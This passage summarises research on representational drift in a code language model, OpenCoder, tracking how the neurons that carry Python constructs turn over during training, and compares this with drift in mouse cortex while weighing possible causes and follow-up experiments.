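A neuron that leaves a carrier set often comes back. Wilam counted about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints. In 57% of them the neuron later rejoined the same set, compared with 17% for other neurons outside the set at the same moment. The median absence was 10,000 steps. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's response fell by more than it differed between the two draws of prompts, so most departures weren't caused by noise at the cutoff.

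The sets themselves did not reappear, as they would have if the model had been switching between a few fixed arrangements. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the carrier set at each checkpoint was most similar to the one immediately before or after it. Wilam infers that each construct has a lasting pool of neurons able to carry it, and that the carrier set is a changing sample from that pool.

The contrast between 57% and 17% probably overstates how special the pool is. About a third of departing neurons were still in the top 10%, just below the cutoff, compared with only about 5% of all neurons outside a set. Neurons near the cutoff can rejoin after a small change. A fairer test would match each departed neuron with one that responded equally strongly but had never been in the set.

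### False settling dates

Under Wilam's original rule, a construct counted as settled once it kept at least 70% of its carriers while the number of tokens grew by a factor of between 1.25 and 2, and continued to do so until the end. By this rule, 12 constructs appeared to settle at the same checkpoint, at 1.527 trillion tokens.

The cause was the spacing of the checkpoints. Fewer neurons remain carriers over a longer stretch of training, and near the end only short stretches are left to measure. At that checkpoint, one construct had kept 72% of its carriers when the token count had grown by a factor of 1.25, but only 61% at a factor of 1.56. The problem was worse on a short branch of training that Wilam also examined, where the checkpoints are so close together that all 169 constructs appeared to settle at the first one.

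Another mistake made the rate of change look constant. Checkpoints late in training are far apart, so Wilam at first divided the turnover between them by the number of steps. That is correct only if turnover grows in proportion to the number of steps. Near 84 billion tokens, turnover was 19% over 1,000 steps but only about 40% over 25,000. Dividing the second figure gives 1.6% per 1,000 steps, about a twelfth of the turnover measured directly. Comparing checkpoints the same number of steps apart showed that the change was slowing.

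Measuring responses in standard deviations can also mislead. By that measure, the response grew for 144 constructs, while the actual activations shrank for 148. The ordinary variation in the neurons' activations had fallen, so a response of the same size equalled more standard deviations.

Wilam's corrected rule requires a visible crossing of the threshold, at least two later checkpoints that confirm it, and agreement between two ways of choosing the comparison checkpoint. No construct meets all three conditions. To check that the rule wasn't too strict to find anything, he added artificial settlings to the measured turnover curves at five points in training, between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The rule detected more than 99% of the abrupt settlings at every point. It detected more than 99% of the gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 or 1.5 trillion. It found no settlings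 in the unaltered curves.

The rule could therefore have missed a construct that began to settle gradually in the last three quarters of training. Under one version of the rule, 159 of the 169 constructs received no verdict because any date would have fallen at the last two checkpoints, too late to confirm. Wilam also corrected the rule after seeing the data. The direct turnover measurements are better evidence that the carriers were still changing, because they don't depend on the rule.

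### Representational drift in the brain

Wilam took his question from neuroscience, where representational drift means that the neurons representing something change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right depending on the colour of the walls at the start. The mice performed almost perfectly for weeks, but the activity of neurons in their parietal cortex changed over that time. Some neurons stopped being most active at a particular place in the maze, some became most active at a different place, and others that had no such place gained one. The mice still needed this area to do the task, since their accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance when the researchers suppressed its activity.

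*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed these recordings. Of the neurons strongly tuned to a location, 60% had changed their tuning after two weeks and 80% after 30 days. A linear formula that predicted the mouse's position from the neurons' activity on one day became less accurate on later days. Changing the formula's weights by about 12–25% per session recovered most of the accuracy. Other brain areas may therefore have to keep adjusting how they respond to these neurons as their tuning changes.

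A similar adjustment could happen in OpenCoder, because training updates every layer at once. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024), a simulated network kept performing well during drift as long as its output weights could adapt. It performed worse when the researchers froze those weights and let the earlier layers drift at random.

Linear probes could still recognise the constructs from OpenCoder's activations with a median accuracy above 99.7% at the three trained checkpoints Wilam tested. But he trained new probes for each checkpoint. Applying the probes from the 84-billion-token checkpoint to the final model would show whether they still work.

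*Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of the drift in the brain to changes in how an animal views the same image. OpenCoder is easier to study than a mouse in this respect because it received identical prompts at every checkpoint. However, the mice had already mastered their task, while OpenCoder's loss on its training text was still falling, which makes the comparison less exact.

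### Candidate causes

Wilam discusses five possible causes and treats none of them as established. The first is free diffusion, in which random variation in the training examples moves the weights in directions that don't affect the loss. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, derived this for a network without activation functions that learns to reproduce its input. A version with two hidden neurons shows the idea. Give both neurons equal input and output weights, cos θ for the first and sin θ for the second. The output for an input *x* is then

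(cos²θ + sin²θ) *x* = *x*

for every angle θ. At 0° the first neuron does all the work, and at 90° the second does. If noise pushes the weights away from this family of solutions, training pulls them back, but nothing resists a change in θ. The angle therefore wanders at random, and the work passes from one neuron to the other without affecting the output.

The derivation predicts slower drift for inputs that the network receives more often. This matches a finding in the mouse's smell cortex by Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020). In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, they report that responses to smells presented daily drifted by 0.4° per day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar smells. But *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) cites studies in which experience destabilised neurons that represent places.

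In OpenCoder, common constructs did not keep a larger share of their neurons than rare ones did. Over the first 84 billion tokens of training, the median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of neurons it kept was −0.07.

The weights also moved less than free diffusion predicts. With the kind of optimiser that most language models use, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the steps were independent, *D* steps would move it by about

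η√*D*

or 0.047 over 25,000 steps at OpenCoder's learning rate of 0.0003. In the one layer Wilam measured, the weights moved about 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late in training. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, which suggests that something confines the weights to a shrinking region.

At least part of the change also has a consistent direction, which random motion alone would not explain. OpenCoder uses different tokens for an indented "for" and one at the start of a line. The overlap between the two tokens' carrier sets rose from 44% of the maximum that noise allows at the first checkpoint to 59% at the end, and it rose for all 12 constructs that have separate tokens for the two positions. The model's response seems to depend less on the particular token as training continues.

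The simple derivation may not apply for another reason. OpenCoder's activation function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation that mixes two neurons would usually change the output. Any freedom to move work between neurons must come from some other redundancy.

A second possibility is that new learning displaces the old carriers. The share of neurons that belonged to no construct's carrier set fell from 23% to 11%, so spare neurons became scarcer. Constructs facing more competition from other carrier sets had slightly higher turnover, but the correlation was only 0.09. Neurons shared by many constructs left their sets least often, but competition should have made them leave more often. These measurements cover only Python, while OpenCoder learned from 607 programming languages, so they could miss much of the competition.

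The third possible cause is branching, in which a neuron may broaden from its original construct to related ones and respond less to the original. The idea comes from research on vision models. Neurons leaving a set at first seemed to gain responses to constructs that shared a token with the original, at 1.4 to 1.8 times the rate expected by chance. Wilam traced this to his prompts. For example, the word "range" appeared in the prompts with "for" loops but not in the matching prompts without them, so neurons that responded to "range" were counted as carriers of "for". When he excluded such cases, the rate fell below chance. The lower rate is only weak evidence against branching, because all the pairs of constructs related by a token shared that token in their prompts.

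Wilam thinks the fourth account, equivalent implementations, is the best supported. Many sets of neurons could perform the same function, and training might move among them. This would explain why the constructs remained readable while the neurons carrying them changed, why neurons that had dropped out returned, and why the weights stayed within a limited region. It doesn't explain what drives the movement. Wilam suggests gradient noise, which would make free diffusion and equivalent implementations two parts of one explanation.

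A construct's forced positions can still provide a training signal after their loss levels off, although Wilam describes that signal as silent after the first 4% of training. A loss of 0.09 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.91 for the correct token, so some pressure to raise that probability remains. In the simulated network with adaptable output weights, a continuing signal of this kind preserved performance during drift.

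Finally, weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even when the training examples give no reason to change it. OpenCoder's developers did not publish their weight decay setting. Wilam calculates that at a standard default, decay would account for a small part of each step, and notes that the weights grew by more than 80% overall. He therefore doesn't consider decay the main cause, but doesn't rule out that it contributed.

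Comparing single steps may understate it, because decay always acts in the same direction while noise partly cancels. With a decay setting λ and no other influence, a weight *w* becomes

*w* e^(−ηλ*D*)

after *D* steps. Over 25,000 steps it would shrink by 7% if λ were 0.01, but by 53% if λ were 0.1, which is also a common choice.

*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) lists further theories of drift in the brain. One proposes that continued training slowly moves a network towards solutions with sparser activity (Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, 2024, *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*). OpenCoder's "for" loop shows no such steady trend. The share of the squared response in the top 5% of neurons rose from 47% to 54% by 84 billion tokens, then fell to 51%.

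### Training the same model on two schedules

Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. Free diffusion makes a strong prediction for this experiment. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, the average squared deviation from the best solutions is proportional to η, and the sideways movement at each step is proportional to η times the deviation. The average squared movement per step is therefore proportional to

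η² × η = η³

so halving the learning rate should reduce it to an eighth. The exact power could differ in a language model, whose optimiser works differently, but turnover should still drop when the learning rate does.

OpenCoder's training included an imperfect version of this test. At 1.57 trillion tokens, its developers started a separate branch with a falling learning rate and ran it for about 100 billion tokens. The carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly in that branch over equal numbers of steps. But the developers also changed the mix of training data when they started the branch, so either change could be responsible.

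The proposed experiment would fix that problem, but a lower learning rate also slows new learning, so the experiment would not separate diffusion from displacement. To separate them, researchers could start several short runs from one late checkpoint at the same learning rate and vary how much unfamiliar text each contains. If new learning displaces the carriers, turnover should be highest in the runs with the most unfamiliar text.

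### Why other studies found stable neurons

Wilam argues that his result doesn't contradict the findings that neurons keep their roles, because the studies followed different kinds of neurons. The stable set in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* contained a few dozen neurons chosen for their effect on the choice of verb, while a carrier set contains thousands chosen for how they respond. Many carriers may have little influence on the next token, in which case little would stop their responses from changing.

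Size alone does not seem to explain the difference. Wilam repeated the analysis with cutoffs that gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, and the sets changed at nearly the same rate relative to the maximum possible. GPT-2's universal neurons make up about 5% of the model, as a carrier set does, yet more than 80% of them kept their status between checkpoints. A neuron can keep that status without keeping its role, however. Choosing neurons by their effect doesn't guarantee stability either. The neurons that contributed most to facts in OLMo-7B were chosen that way, as the agreement neurons were, but most of them changed.

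The learning rate could also contribute to the difference. Pythia's was falling while its agreement neurons stayed in place, whereas OpenCoder's was constant. To test whether a small core of neurons stays stable under a constant rate, one could rank OpenCoder's neurons by how much they affect the prediction of a colon where Python's grammar requires one, then follow the top 20 through training.

All the evidence about OpenCoder comes from one training run, and the results for loss and reliance cover only 16 constructs. The first checkpoint, at 4.19 billion tokens, is too late to show how the carriers formed, because by then the two draws of prompts already agreed on 84% of a typical carrier set. In Pythia-70M, the wave of German detectors had already formed by the same number of tokens, so OpenCoder could have had many short-lived detectors for each construct before its first checkpoint.

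Pythia's earlier checkpoints could fill this gap. Wilam has already checked his prompts on Pythia-1.4B, where 166 of the 188 constructs he built are readable, compared with 169 in OpenCoder.
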